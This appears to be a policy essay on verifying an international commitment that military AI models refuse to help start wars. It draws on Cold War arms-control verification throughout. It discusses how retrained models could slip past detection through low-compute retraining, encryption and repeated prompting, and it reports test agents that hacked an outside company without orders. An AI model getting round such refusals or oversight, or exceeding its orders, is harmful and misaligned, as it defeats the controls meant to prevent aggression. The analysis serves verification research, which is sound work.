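Some small violations remain militarily insignificant however many there are. Hafemeister reviews six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty that the American government reported in 1993. Crews moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty forbade it, in nearly 200 transits of which the Soviets themselves had given notice. Inspectors found two SS-12 missiles at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials would not let Americans X-ray missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk. Hafemeister attributes the violations mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty by the end of May 1991, and the two found at the base equalled about a tenth of one per cent of that number. The six violations were also of different kinds, and a late notification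 and a blocked X-ray do not together give anyone a larger force.

Repeated breaches of the same kind are more worrying than a single one. Under New START, inspectors could choose one missile at a base and count its warheads. The U.S. Senate report considers a case in which a missile carried more warheads than Russia had declared for it, but the same number as other missiles of its type legitimately carried. One such discrepancy would be hard to distinguish from a clerical error, while several would suggest systematic cheating, though it could still be difficult to prove. One extra warhead on a single missile is trivial, but if Russia were already at the limit of 1,550, one extra on each of 200 missiles would put it 13 per cent over.

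Krass reports that in the early cases one group, which he calls legalistic, wanted the United States to object to every breach, because a rival might use small ones to test American resolve. Krass preferred to judge breaches by their military significance, since standards of political significance change whenever a new leadership takes office. He also warned that stricter monitoring would produce more false alarms. His approach is more workable for isolated breaches, but it can fail with the kind of series of breaches that worried James Baker.

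A government can deal with this by keeping a running total and acting before the total becomes significant. Suppose that 100 hidden missiles would matter, that the violator can add ten a month, and that a response takes three months. The government then has to start responding when it believes there are 70, although 70 do not yet threaten it. If the violator could add 30 a month, the government would have to start at ten. If the violator could add all 100 in a week, no partial total would give enough warning.

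### What the thresholds assume

These thresholds are based on the assumption that violations come in countable units and that a violator needs time to accumulate enough of them. The units are missiles, warheads, kilograms of plutonium or tonnes of nerve agent. The radar was a single object, but it took years to build, and a defence based on it would have needed many interceptors.

Krass relied on the same assumption when he sorted violations by military significance and by intent. He found almost no violations that were both significant and unintentional. He thought that a country could not acquire a significant advantage by accident, and that unauthorized people could hardly do so without some intelligence agency noticing. He added that such violations might become more of a problem if arsenals were very small.

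Biological weapons fit the assumption poorly. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a small culture, so the amount in storage on a given day is a poor guide to what a country could use a few weeks later. The U.S. Senate report treats the Soviet Union's secret biological programme as much more serious than the usual compliance disputes. It also says the United States could do little about the violation except publicize the evidence and prepare for possible attacks in a war.

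Uploading also weakened the assumption. The treaty allowed both countries to store existing warheads, so either could begin a large increase in deployed warheads without first committing a violation that the other could count. But crews would still have had to load the warheads one missile at a time.

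## Which violations of an AI commitment would be militarily significant

B's 200 planning models all run the same weights, so once its engineers have retrained one copy, they can send the new file to the other 199 machines. B then goes from no altered models to 200 in the time the transfer takes. A could not count altered copies as they accumulated and act when the total neared a danger point, because there might never be a day when only 20 or 70 copies were altered.

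### Why counting fails

The number of copies is also a poor measure of what a violation could do, because a model reaches everyone who uses the software around it. The American armed forces' main AI platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, which analyses battlefield data and identifies targets. An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Palantir told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (The News International). Changing a model behind such a platform could alter the work of all those users without any new machines.

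Real armed forces change their software less smoothly than B does in the example. In March 2026, after a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its commands to stop using the company's models within six months. Maven had been using one of them, Claude, to analyse its data, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But changing supplier takes more work than loading new weights for a model that already runs on the same machines. B might still need weeks if its headquarters used separate networks or different versions of the model. A cannot count on that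 delay, so it has to plan for B making the change quickly.

Hardware is easier to count than software. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, explains that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. A limit on chips would cap the number of copies B could run, but it would not reveal how they behave, since the same chips can run a model that refuses or one that complies.

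A could instead require B's models to decline a minimum share of forbidden requests in a test, such as 99 per cent. The refusal rate could fall in small steps, so it looks more like a count of missiles. But staff can ask more than once. If a model declines each request with probability *r*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *r*ⁿ. With a refusal rate of 99 per cent, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one plan. At 95 per cent, the chance is over 99 per cent.

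Real attempts are not independent. A model that declines one wording will probably decline similar ones, although staff can learn from each refusal how to word the next request. Each success also yields only one plan, and a long campaign might need thousands. A weakened refusal would therefore hinder a long campaign much more than an opening strike, which is what A fears most.

### Three questions

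Since A cannot count violations, it has to judge each one by what it would allow B to do. No treaty or official document sets out how to do this for AI. The following test is an inference from the nuclear cases, and no government has adopted it:

1. Does the altered system have authority over force?
2. Would the attack be slower, weaker or impossible if the system still refused?
3. Could the other side's existing forces absorb the difference?

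A violation is militarily significant if the answers are yes, yes and no.

The question about authority has a precedent in a proposal by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, for inspecting military drones and similar machines. Inspectors would mark the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those governing the use of force, as "verification zones" and examine only those. CSET wanted to establish whether an AI could command a weapon at all, whereas A already accepts that B's drones carry AI and wants to know how it will behave. A can still sort B's systems by function in the same way.

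The definition of authority over force needs to be broad enough to cover planning models, which do not fire weapons themselves. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software from defence contractors that automatically assigns tasks to drones, and software that proposes sequences of attack to soldiers. Both should count as having authority over force, which a system has if it can direct or release weapons itself, or if commanders ordinarily turn its output into orders.

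To answer the question about speed and strength, A has to compare how the same attack would go if B's AI system complied and if it refused, leaving B's officers to do the work. A needs this comparison because an AI system can be very useful to an army and still make little difference to a particular attack.

The question about absorbing the difference comes from Robert Gates's argument for New START that American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had. It covers only forces that A already has in place. Dispersing aircraft after an alarm is a response, and it works only if the alarm comes in time. A can answer this question fairly well because it concerns A's own forces, but A will be much less certain how much B depends on AI.

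### Applying the test

The verdicts below assume that B's headquarters depend heavily on their planning models and that A has no large reserve beyond B's reach.

| Violation | Militarily significant? |
|---|---|
| A retrained laboratory copy | No, as long as its output stays in the laboratory |
| Retrained planning models in every headquarters | Yes |
| Retrained drones only | Depends on their number, their range and A's air defences |
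| Retrained weights kept in storage | Not until B loads them |
| Unchanged weights given false facts about who attacked first | Yes |
| An agent that exceeds its orders | Usually not, unless it damages something A cannot do without |

B's researchers might retrain a copy on an isolated machine for a good reason, such as finding out how easily an intruder could remove the refusal. That copy has no authority over force, but it could draft the plan for an opening strike that the 200 copies in the headquarters had declined to draft, and someone could carry the plan out of the building on paper. A would therefore need to know who receives the laboratory's output, which the machine's location indicates only roughly.

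The retrained headquarters models meet all three conditions. Commanders turn their output into orders, B's staff could not plan nearly as fast without them, and A has no reserve to fall back on. B might not need to retrain every model it owns. Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", and the department now buys from several companies. If B did the same, it could retrain one supplier's model and send all the forbidden requests there. Using several suppliers protects an army if one of them is bad, but it also gives the army more chances to find or make a model that will carry out such requests.

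Retrained drones have the most direct control over force. But if only the drones were retrained, the planning models would still refuse to direct them, and officers would have to choose targets and routes for up to 10,000 aircraft. Whether A could withstand the attack would depend partly on its own AI. Aaron McLean, an analyst quoted in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, said of Israel's missile defences that no human team could decide in real time which of hundreds of incoming drones and missiles to intercept. A might stop 500 drones with automated defences but be overwhelmed without them.

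Counting also works better for drones than for anything else B has, because B may have to load the new model onto each drone, and 100 altered drones are less dangerous than 10,000. A numerical threshold would make sense if A could tell which drones B had altered.

Retrained weights in storage resemble the warheads that New START allowed both countries to keep off their missiles. They threaten nobody until B loads them, and how quickly B could do so determines how much warning A would get. Treating storage itself as the significant violation would be a mistake, because B would probably be in breach on the day it signed. Developers usually train refusals into a model that already works, so B would have an earlier version without them unless it had deleted every backup. A could hardly confirm such a deletion. Lamberth and Scharre mention that Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto a public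 message board although the company had tried to limit access, and A would have less control over B's files than Meta had over its own.

In the case of false facts, B's government leaves the models unchanged and gets their help by inventing an attack by A. The effect on A is the same as if B had retrained the models, so the violation is just as significant. It may be harder to organise than retraining, which a few engineers can do. B would have to fake radar tracks, casualty reports and messages that agree with each other, and more people would have to take part or be deceived. B would also have to keep up the deception for as long as it needed the models' help.

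Whether this is a violation depends on the wording of the commitment. B would have broken a promise that its systems would not help begin an attack, but not a promise only to leave its models' weights alone. The broader wording is better for A, but under it, inspectors could confirm that every weight was unchanged without confirming that B was complying.

### Violations that nobody intended

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without asking for approval at every step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not intended this. According to its August incident report and press coverage, it identified its own agents as the probable attackers only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. The agents controlled no weapons, and a company's test is a poor guide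 to how an army would supervise armed systems. But the incident shows that agents can attack an outside organisation without anyone ordering it, and that their developer may not know at first.

Suppose B orders an agent to track A's ships, and the agent disables one of A's coastal radars to do the job better. The agent had authority over force, at least in the sense that it could damage a military system, and the attack would not have happened if it had refused. A can probably manage without one radar for a day, so the violation is not militarily significant. It would have been significant if the agent had disabled the warning system that A relies on to detect a nuclear attack.

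Krass found that almost no violations were both significant and unintentional, but this is less reassuring when copies of a model share weights. If one copy misreads an order in a way that leads to an attack, the others have the same flaw and may make the same mistake when they receive similar orders. An accident with a missile usually involves one missile, whereas this error could occur in many headquarters on the same day.

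The three questions leave out B's intentions because A can work out how much harm a violation could do without knowing them. Intentions matter more for predicting what happens next. A government that planned the violation will probably have aircraft and troops ready to exploit it, while a government surprised by its own agent will usually want to stop it. A could therefore learn more from how B's forces move than from B's explanation, since B would call a deliberate attack an accident if it thought A might believe that.

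Even an accidental violation of no military importance could destroy the commitment. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Those wars were already under way, and governments at peace may be more patient. But if A responded to B's accident by removing the refusals from its own models, both sides would be less safe.

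### The threshold in Article 8 bis

International criminal law already has a threshold for how serious an attack must be to count as a crime. Under Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, an act of aggression is a crime when it is a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter "by its character, gravity and scale". Member states adopted the text at the Review Conference of the Rome Statute, in *The crime of aggression* (2010), and the court has had jurisdiction over the crime since 17 July 2018. The crime covers only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. The conference also agreed that character, gravity and scale must together justify calling a violation manifest, and that none is enough alone. *Ratification and Implementation of the Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression* (2019),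 a handbook by Liechtenstein's mission to the United Nations and three institutes, explains that this restricts the crime to very serious and unambiguously illegal uses of force.

A and B could not simply adopt this threshold, because it applies to acts of aggression and they need a threshold for preparations. The definition of the crime covers a leader's "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of an act of aggression, but the Elements of Crimes, which help the court interpret the treaty, require that the act "was committed". On that reading, a president who has the planning models retrained and then decides not to attack has not committed the crime of aggression.

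Olasolo and Carcano (2017) dispute this in *The ICC Preventive Function with Respect to the Crime of Aggression*. They argue that the ordinary meaning of Article 8 bis covers planning whether or not an attack follows, and that the Elements cannot amend the Statute because they exist only to assist the court. They also think prosecutors should be able to step in before an attack, since aggression usually takes extensive planning and other governments often have substantial information about it. Their textual argument is serious, but they acknowledge much opposition among scholars and practitioners, and the ratification handbook likewise treats the occurrence of an act of aggression as part of the crime.

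Their reading would not help A much even if the court accepted it. Judges would still need something whose character, gravity and scale they could assess. A written plan to invade on a certain date would meet that need, but a retrained model would not, because its weights would be the same whether B removed the refusal to attack next week or to give its generals the option in some future crisis.

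Legal seriousness and military significance can also differ once an attack has begun. A strike on three command posts is small in scale, but it could leave A unable to direct its defence. If B seized a remote island, the violation might be manifest while A's main forces remained intact. If the commitment used Article 8 bis to define what the models must refuse, B could train them to help with any attack that its lawyers placed just below the threshold. The rule in the example avoids this problem because it has no threshold of seriousness.

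The Statute's treatment of knowledge is more useful. Under the Elements, prosecutors must prove that a leader knew the facts that made the use of force unlawful, but not that the leader made a legal judgement about it. A leader of B who invented an attack by A would know those facts, and would not be excused because the model had mistakenly classed B's actions as self-defence. A and B could write the same principle into their commitment, making B responsible for what its government knew when it used the models.

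According to Olasolo and Carcano, the definition does not bind powers including the United States, China and Russia, so the parties would probably have to write it into the commitment themselves.

### How much the force relies on AI

One objection to the test is that every removal of the refusal is significant. B has little reason to remove it except to keep open the option of starting a war. B can also turn a single altered copy into 200 before A has assessed the change, so a government that waited for proof of military effect might respond too late.

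The objection is correct that any removal is a warning about B's intentions, and A would have good reason to demand an explanation. Under Reagan's standard of effective verification, a removal might also call for a political response. But if A treated a laboratory experiment as seriously as the conversion of every headquarters, it would put its forces on alert for both, and B could mistake the alert for preparations to attack. The objection is strongest where B's whole force depends on the models and A has little margin. In that case even a laboratory copy deserves close attention, because B needs only to distribute it.

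The opposite objection is that no removal is significant, because human officers could do the same work. States planned wars of aggression long before they had AI, and humans still make the decisions, at least formally. According to The News International, Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets in Maven. If officers approve every strike, they could presumably plan the strikes too.

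During the American campaign against Iran in March 2026, Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with perhaps less than four hours before the next strike. He said a human was still "in the loop", but AI was doing analysis that used to take days. Officers can approve targets at that rate only because software has already prepared them. Montgomery was not part of the operation, and the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI, so his figures are better evidence that AI had a large effect than of how large it was.

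Reliance on AI also seems to vary a good deal within a single military. The Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in March that AI-enabled decision-making should become "the cornerstone of our strategy". In September an official told Vincent that work that took him four hours on government systems took 20 minutes on his own computer with a commercial model. This is one person's account of office work, but it suggests that some of the department was still getting little from AI.

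The kind of attack matters as well. Airfields and barracks do not move, so human planners can take months to prepare a surprise attack on them, and B's officers may hardly need the AI's help. They would need it more when A's forces were moving, since a plan for hitting a mobile launcher goes out of date within hours, and after the first day, when they had to make new plans under pressure. A commitment against aggression would therefore protect A's mobile forces much better than its fixed bases.

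A simple calculation shows how reliance on AI affects whether a violation is militarily significant. Suppose that A has 300 mobile missile launchers, which move every 12 hours, and needs 100 of them to survive an attack. B destroys every launcher that its officers can find and assign to a weapon before the launcher moves. In the first and third rows of the table, the officers can do this for 50 launchers without AI and 250 with it. In the second row, they can do it for 150 without AI and 170 with it.

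| Situation | A's survivors if B's models refuse | A's survivors if B's models comply |
|---|---|---|
| B relies heavily on AI | 250 | 50 |
| B relies little on AI | 150 | 130 |
| B relies heavily on AI, but 120 of A's launchers are on ships out of reach | 250 | 120 |

B commits the same violation in every row, but it leaves A with fewer launchers than it needs only in the first. The second row supports the argument that human officers could do the work anyway. In the third, A has made the violation insignificant by changing its own forces, much as the United States did with submarines. If B's officers could find 220 launchers without AI, A would have only 80 left even if the models refused, and the commitment would not protect it.

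The commitment is hard to value because its benefit and the harm from a violation both grow with B's dependence on AI. Both are small if B hardly uses AI, but if B depends on it for everything, the promise could prevent a war and breaking it could help B win one. A commitment signed while both armies were still experimenting with AI would become more important each year as new officers learned to plan with the models and fewer of them practised planning without. A violation that A could safely ignore in the first year might therefore be decisive in the tenth, even if the text had not changed.

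A would therefore have to keep revising its estimate of how much B relies on AI. This is fairly easy if B is the United States, because its officials discuss the subject in letters, hearings and interviews. If B had a more secretive government, A would have to infer this from how B's forces exercise and fight.

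## What national technical means can and cannot see

If B's government is secretive, A has to learn about B's AI mostly from outside B's territory. The United States had this problem with the Soviet Union in the 1970s and relied on national technical means (NTM), meaning its own satellites, radars and electronic sensors. These could count missile silos but not the warheads on the missiles, so negotiators wrote rules into the ABM and SALT treaties to make monitoring easier. The problem is much worse with AI because almost everything that matters about a model is inside it.

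### Sensors that the treaties left undefined

By 1979 American satellites could photograph Soviet territory, detect heat through camouflage and make radar images through cloud. According to Milburn and Watman's Mershon Center paper, the best cameras could pick out objects between six inches and a foot across from 100 miles up. Early-warning satellites detected the hot exhaust of rising missiles. Radars in Turkey, Alaska and the Pacific tracked test flights, and other satellites intercepted telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test. Such precise claims need some caution, because Perry, a RAND Corporation analyst, remarked in the conference paper *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that unofficial estimates of these capabilities varied wildly, since there was little hard information and little chance of being challenged.

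The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. According to Perry, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested to Belgium's foreign minister in July 1963 that satellites could replace inspectors in verifying a nuclear test ban. Moscow dropped its objection to satellites that year without explaining why. Krass, in a chapter of his 1985 study, SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, thinks Soviet leaders had realised that satellites would be as useful to them as to the Americans. Washington made acceptance easier by saying nothing publicly about its own satellites until 1978.

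The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", in a manner consistent with international law. Neither that treaty nor the SALT agreements defined the phrase, although SALT II took several paragraphs to define when a warhead is independently targetable. Krass gives both sides' reasons for the omission. The United States did not want to discuss its secret systems with the Soviet Union, and a list that omitted them might have left them unprotected. The Soviet Union did not want to recognise American listening posts in third countries, and the United States would not accept a definition that excluded them.

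The vague wording let both countries introduce new sensors without renegotiating the treaties. It also let either country declare that a sensor was used for spying and therefore had no protection. Soviet writers argued that satellites were lawful only while they monitored treaties, but nobody could apply that distinction, because the same photograph of a missile base serves both monitoring and spying.

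### How the treaties helped the sensors

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The concealment promise did not require either country to change its existing construction practices. Perry reports that Americans later thought the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of this exemption.

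SALT II, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), went further. The United States never ratified it, but its text shows most clearly how negotiators tried to make hidden properties visible. The treaty capped heavy bombers. To keep the 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers out of the count, the Soviet Union had to give them "functionally related observable differences" within six months. These were features, visible to the other side's NTM, which indicated that an aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job, so a different coat of paint would not have been enough. For some existing bombers, however, the treaty accepted any external difference that distinguished those with long-range cruise missiles from those without.

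Missiles with several warheads were harder to identify because a satellite could not see under the nose cone. Milburn and Watman thought that silos for such missiles looked different from others. Two years earlier, Perry had called NTM's ability to tell a multiple-warhead missile from a similar single-warhead one "nonexistent". SALT II avoided the problem with a counting rule. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The same rule applied to launchers, except those used for tests and training. The treaty also counted all the intercontinental missile launchers around two Soviet towns, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, against the multiple-warhead limits, whatever was in them.

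The rule worked because a flight test is hard to hide. American radars and ships could detect warheads separating and heading for different targets, and after that nobody needed to inspect the missiles in their silos. The rule was designed to overcount missiles with multiple warheads. If a country put single warheads on 50 missiles of a tested type, all 50 still counted as carrying several, but the country could avoid this by deploying a type it had never tested with more than one.

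SALT II had no equally good rule for telemetry. It allowed each country to encrypt its missile test data unless this impeded verification, but it did not specify which data verification required. Soviet engineers had started encrypting in the mid-1970s, after Soviet spies discovered how much American satellites could intercept. When the United States complained in the joint commission, Soviet officials reportedly asked which data it needed. An honest answer would have revealed what the Americans could and could not collect. START eventually banned the encryption of telemetry from missile tests, and Woolf notes that the two sides also exchanged tapes of the data and the information needed to interpret them.

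Krass suggests that satellite photography won acceptance partly because it was difficult to obstruct. Hiding a silo takes elaborate and unreliable camouflage, and stopping a satellite means attacking it. By contrast, encrypting a radio signal such as telemetry is easy. Monitoring an AI model from outside is like monitoring telemetry, since B can encrypt the model's weights in storage and in transit. B also has a good reason to encrypt them, because thieves and foreign spies would like to have them. A clause against deliberate concealment would therefore raise the Soviet question again, since A would have to say which information about the model it needed, and B could reply that releasing it would give away military secrets.

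### Four chances to notice a missile

Milburn and Watman used a calculation to try to show how hard it would be to develop a new missile in secret. The CIA's archive holds a copy of their paper, but the agency did not write it. They wrote it for a mock hearing that an academic seminar staged, whose members were not arms control specialists by training. Milburn was a professor of psychology and public policy, and Watman was a doctoral candidate in political science.

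They divided a missile programme into research, development, testing, production and deployment. They assumed that the United States had little chance of seeing the research. For each of the other four stages they supposed a 0.5 probability of detection, which they considered a worst case. The programme stays secret only if American intelligence misses all four, and the probability of that is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625,

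or about 0.06. The United States would therefore have a 94 per cent chance of noticing the programme at some stage, even with sensors no better than a coin toss at each one.

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if missing one stage does not make the United States more likely to miss the next, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A ministry that is good at hiding a laboratory will probably be good at hiding a factory, and if it learns when satellites pass overhead, it can use the timetable at every stage. American analysts who have dismissed one warning may also dismiss the next for the same reason. Krass describes how the middle levels of an intelligence agency tend to pass on evidence that fits what their superiors already believe and reject evidence that does not.

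The effect can be large. Suppose the violator is equally likely to be good or bad at concealment, and its skill is the same at all four stages. The average probability of detection at each stage is still 50 per cent in every row of the table.

| Detection at each stage if concealment is good | Detection at each stage if concealment is bad | Chance that all four stages escape notice |
|---|---|---|
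| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 70% | 12% |
| 10% | 90% | 33% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

The first row gives Milburn and Watman's answer. The last row shows the result if the four stages amount to a single test that the violator either passes or fails.

Different sensors watched different stages, and the Mershon Center paper reasonably emphasises that one sensor was often strong where another was weak. For example, radar could still detect a missile's test flight when a roof hid the factory from cameras. The true figure for a Soviet missile was probably somewhere between the first row and the last, but the paper contains no data to show where.

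Perry also disagreed with the inputs. He thought a state could conceal most of the essential work on a new strategic weapon, except for the final testing and training. He also doubted that late detection was worth much. A country whose new missile was discovered after it had been partly deployed might gain nearly as much as if nobody had noticed, because other governments would already have to take the missile into account. The four-stage calculation counts a detection in the last stage the same as one in the first. By Milburn and Watman's numbers, there is a one in four chance that the United States would notice nothing until production had begun.

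The calculation also applies only to new types of missile. Extra copies of an old type need no development or testing, so only two stages remain and the chance of escaping detection at both rises to 25 per cent. Retraining a model is closer to this case than to building a new missile. B's engineers can prepare examples, retrain a copy, check it and distribute it, all indoors and on equipment already in use. Adding stages helps only when A has a reasonable chance of seeing each one. If A's sensors had a 2 per cent chance of noticing each of these four steps, the retraining would have about a 92 per cent chance (0.98⁴) of escaping detection.

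### What the same sensors see of AI

The AI industry's large equipment is easy to see. A big data centre takes many months to build, needs its own electrical substations and gives off heat day and night, so it would be a good target even for the satellites of 1979. Chips leave customs records when they cross borders. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a global monitoring network for a future AI treaty. The network would draw on power-grid data, semiconductor exports and patterns in cloud computing use. A could use information like this to estimate how many advanced chips B has and roughly how many copies of a model B could run.

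National technical means could not show what the chips were doing. The Uppsala article points out that the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Power use might show that a cluster is busy, but a model that refuses to plan an attack uses about as much electricity as one that agrees. Retraining a model also doesn't change how much disk space its weights take up.

A's best chance of detecting a change would be to catch the retraining itself, but retraining can use far less computing than the original training, which makes it harder to detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which has published unusually detailed figures, reported that V3, a model it released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million chip-hours to train, or about eight weeks of continuous work on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Only about 5,000 of those hours, or 0.2 per cent, went on the final round, which taught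 the model how to respond to users. In 2025 the company reported that a much more ambitious retraining, which produced the reasoning model R1 from the same base, had taken about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of V3's total.

| Work | Chip-hours | Time on 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 in full | 2,790,000 | About 5 years |
| Producing R1 from V3's base version | 147,000 | About 3 months |
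| Final round of V3's training | 5,000 | Just over 3 days |

Sixty-four chips fit into a few racks of servers. If removing a refusal took as much computing as V3's final round, B could do it in a back room of almost any data centre, and the illustrative five days for retraining and checking would be about right. Removing a refusal would probably take less computing, since the final round covered much more than when to refuse.

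These figures come from the company itself and leave out experiments before the final runs. Both models are also old by late 2026. Developers now put far more computing into the later rounds of training to improve models' reasoning and ability to act as agents, so a satellite or a power meter might detect some kinds of retraining. But B only needs to remove one habit from its existing model, not make the model more capable.

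A could therefore use NTM to detect that B was training a powerful new model, but would be very unlikely to detect that B had removed a refusal from an existing one.

A and B could still protect the sensors with the old rules. In an Uppsala database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015, all ten clauses against interfering with NTM and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral agreements. Multilateral treaties outside this database may contain such clauses, but the finding suggests that A and B, as two rivals, would have more precedents to copy than a larger group would. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like to see a multilateral AI treaty that protects NTM, which they regard as something new.

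For A and B, non-interference might mean that neither jams satellites over the other's data centres nor falsifies the power data it has agreed to share. A could then keep counting B's machines, but B would not have to show A any weights, because NTM cannot read them.

### Spies, intercepts and exercises

A's best source might be an agent inside B's programme who could copy the weights. A could then run the model on its own machines and send it the forbidden requests. Cold War satellites offered nothing comparable, because they could photograph a missile but not provide one to test. A would still have to be sure that the stolen file was the version B used and not a decoy, and the copy would be out of date as soon as B retrained the original.

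An engineer who simply reported that B had removed the refusal would be less convincing. Perry left conventional espionage and defectors out of his survey of verification methods because of doubts about their credibility. He also noted that a government may have to reveal what it knows to make a violator stop, and that it can lose the source by doing so. This problem affects satellites as well as spies. Very few people in B would know about the retraining, so even a vague accusation might lead B's security service to A's informant.

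According to Krass, states do not generally recognise the interception of communications as a legitimate form of NTM, with a narrow exception for missile telemetry. B would be free to encrypt its orders, and probably would. A might still notice that a large file had gone out to 200 headquarters, but armies update their software all the time, whereas a new missile silo had few innocent explanations. Suppose that B sends out a new version twice a month and that A detects every transfer. Over ten years A would see 240 of them. If one of those versions lacked the refusal, an analyst would have to raise the alarm every time to be sure of catching it, and 239 of those alarms would be false.

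Military exercises are the closest equivalent to missile tests. Milburn and Watman argued that a military needs between ten and thirty test flights before it trusts a new missile, and that these flights reveal it. B's engineers can test a retrained model thousands of times on an isolated server, so they don't need outdoor tests. But before relying on the model in a war, B's generals would probably want to see their staffs use its plans and their drones carry them out. A's satellites could photograph a rehearsal that involved hundreds of drones.

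Satellite photographs of a rehearsal would show A what B's forces could do, but they would be weak evidence about whether B's model still refuses to help with aggression. The commitment allows B to defend itself, and a rehearsal of a counter-attack on A's harbours looks much like a rehearsal of a first strike. A model with its refusal intact would help with the counter-attack. To tell the two apart, A would need the scenario that B's staff gave the model, including who was supposed to have attacked first. That scenario is in a briefing document, so A would need a spy or an intercept to get it.

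Some commanders accept more risk than Milburn and Watman assumed. Perry pointed out that both superpowers had deployed missiles before fully testing them, and that Germany had done the same with several advanced weapons in 1944 and 1945. If B were desperate or in a hurry, it might skip the rehearsal. A would therefore have little reason to feel reassured if it saw no rehearsals on B's exercise grounds for a year.

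### A counting rule for AI

Since A cannot tell which models have the refusal, it could borrow the idea behind the rule for multiple warheads and assume the worst about all of them. A and B might agree that any military AI system counts as unrestrained if its owner could retrain it within 30 days, the interval between inspections in the example. A would then need to know only how many systems B had and how quickly B could change them, and would no longer have to look inside the models.

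Every system would count, because B can retrain all 200 planning models and, given time to load the new version, probably all 10,000 drones. The SALT rule was useful because it separated missile types a country had tested with several warheads from types it had not, and a country could choose to build the second kind. Ordinary AI hardware offers no such choice, so an honest B that carefully trained its models to refuse would get the same count as a B that did not.

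A and B could agree to a less sweeping rule, under which all copies of a model would count as unrestrained if any copy had ever complied with a forbidden request in a test. This is closer to what SALT II did. But the SALT II negotiators could rely on test flights because radar could follow them, and B can run its tests unobserved. Honest testers would also trigger the rule by accident, since a model that refuses forbidden requests 99 per cent of the time will eventually comply with one.

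Visible differences might make part of the idea workable. The Soviet tankers were left out of the bomber count because they looked unable to serve as bombers, and some of B's drones could be left out for the same reason. A surveillance drone with no place to mount a weapon, or with too little range to reach A, could not do much in an attack even with a retrained model. B could also build drones whose model is permanently fixed in the chip. These would look like any other drone from the air, so inspection or attestation (technical proof of what a machine is running) would have to distinguish them. Neither approach helps with planning models, which run on ordinary servers and need no range.

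The rule would also need a numerical limit. SALT II limited each country to 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, and the counting rule determined which launchers counted towards that total. A and B might each agree to have no more than 2,000 armed drones with retrainable models. Satellites could help check that number, at least for drones large enough to need runways or hangars. But the limit would have little connection to whether B's systems would help start a war, because B could comply with it and still use all 2,000 drones in a first strike.

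If A has only NTM to rely on, it should still plan its defences on the pessimistic assumption that B's models will do whatever B's government asks. The commitment would then not change how many aircraft A keeps on alert, and signing it would save A nothing.

B's promise would still have some uses. If a spy or defector later produced good evidence that B had broken it, other governments would have a reason to side with A. The refusals might also stop one of B's models from starting a fight that B's leaders did not want. A would benefit from that even if it could verify nothing, although B would have less reason to maintain the refusals if A gave it no credit for them.

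## Whether detection can come in time when retraining takes days

Suppose that A has inspectors inside B's headquarters who can tell an altered model from an intact one, which satellites cannot do. The standard still requires them to find the altered model early enough that A's warning time is at least as long as its response time. If B starts a violation on day 0 and can benefit from it on day *d*, and A needs *r* days to respond, then A must detect the violation by day *d* − *r*. In the example, B needs five days and A needs three, so A has two days to detect the violation. If A needed longer to respond than B needed to cheat, A would be too late even if it detected the violation immediately.

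### How long older violations took

Timely detection was easy to achieve for missile programmes. Milburn and Watman's Mershon Center paper estimated that a major weapons programme took at least about ten years from research to deployment. A country that needed two years to prepare a response could miss such a programme for eight years and still respond in time.

Nuclear material can become a weapon much faster. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of material, which is how long a country would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb. Its 2001 safeguards glossary also gave "timeliness detection goals", which determined how often inspectors should check each kind.

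| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

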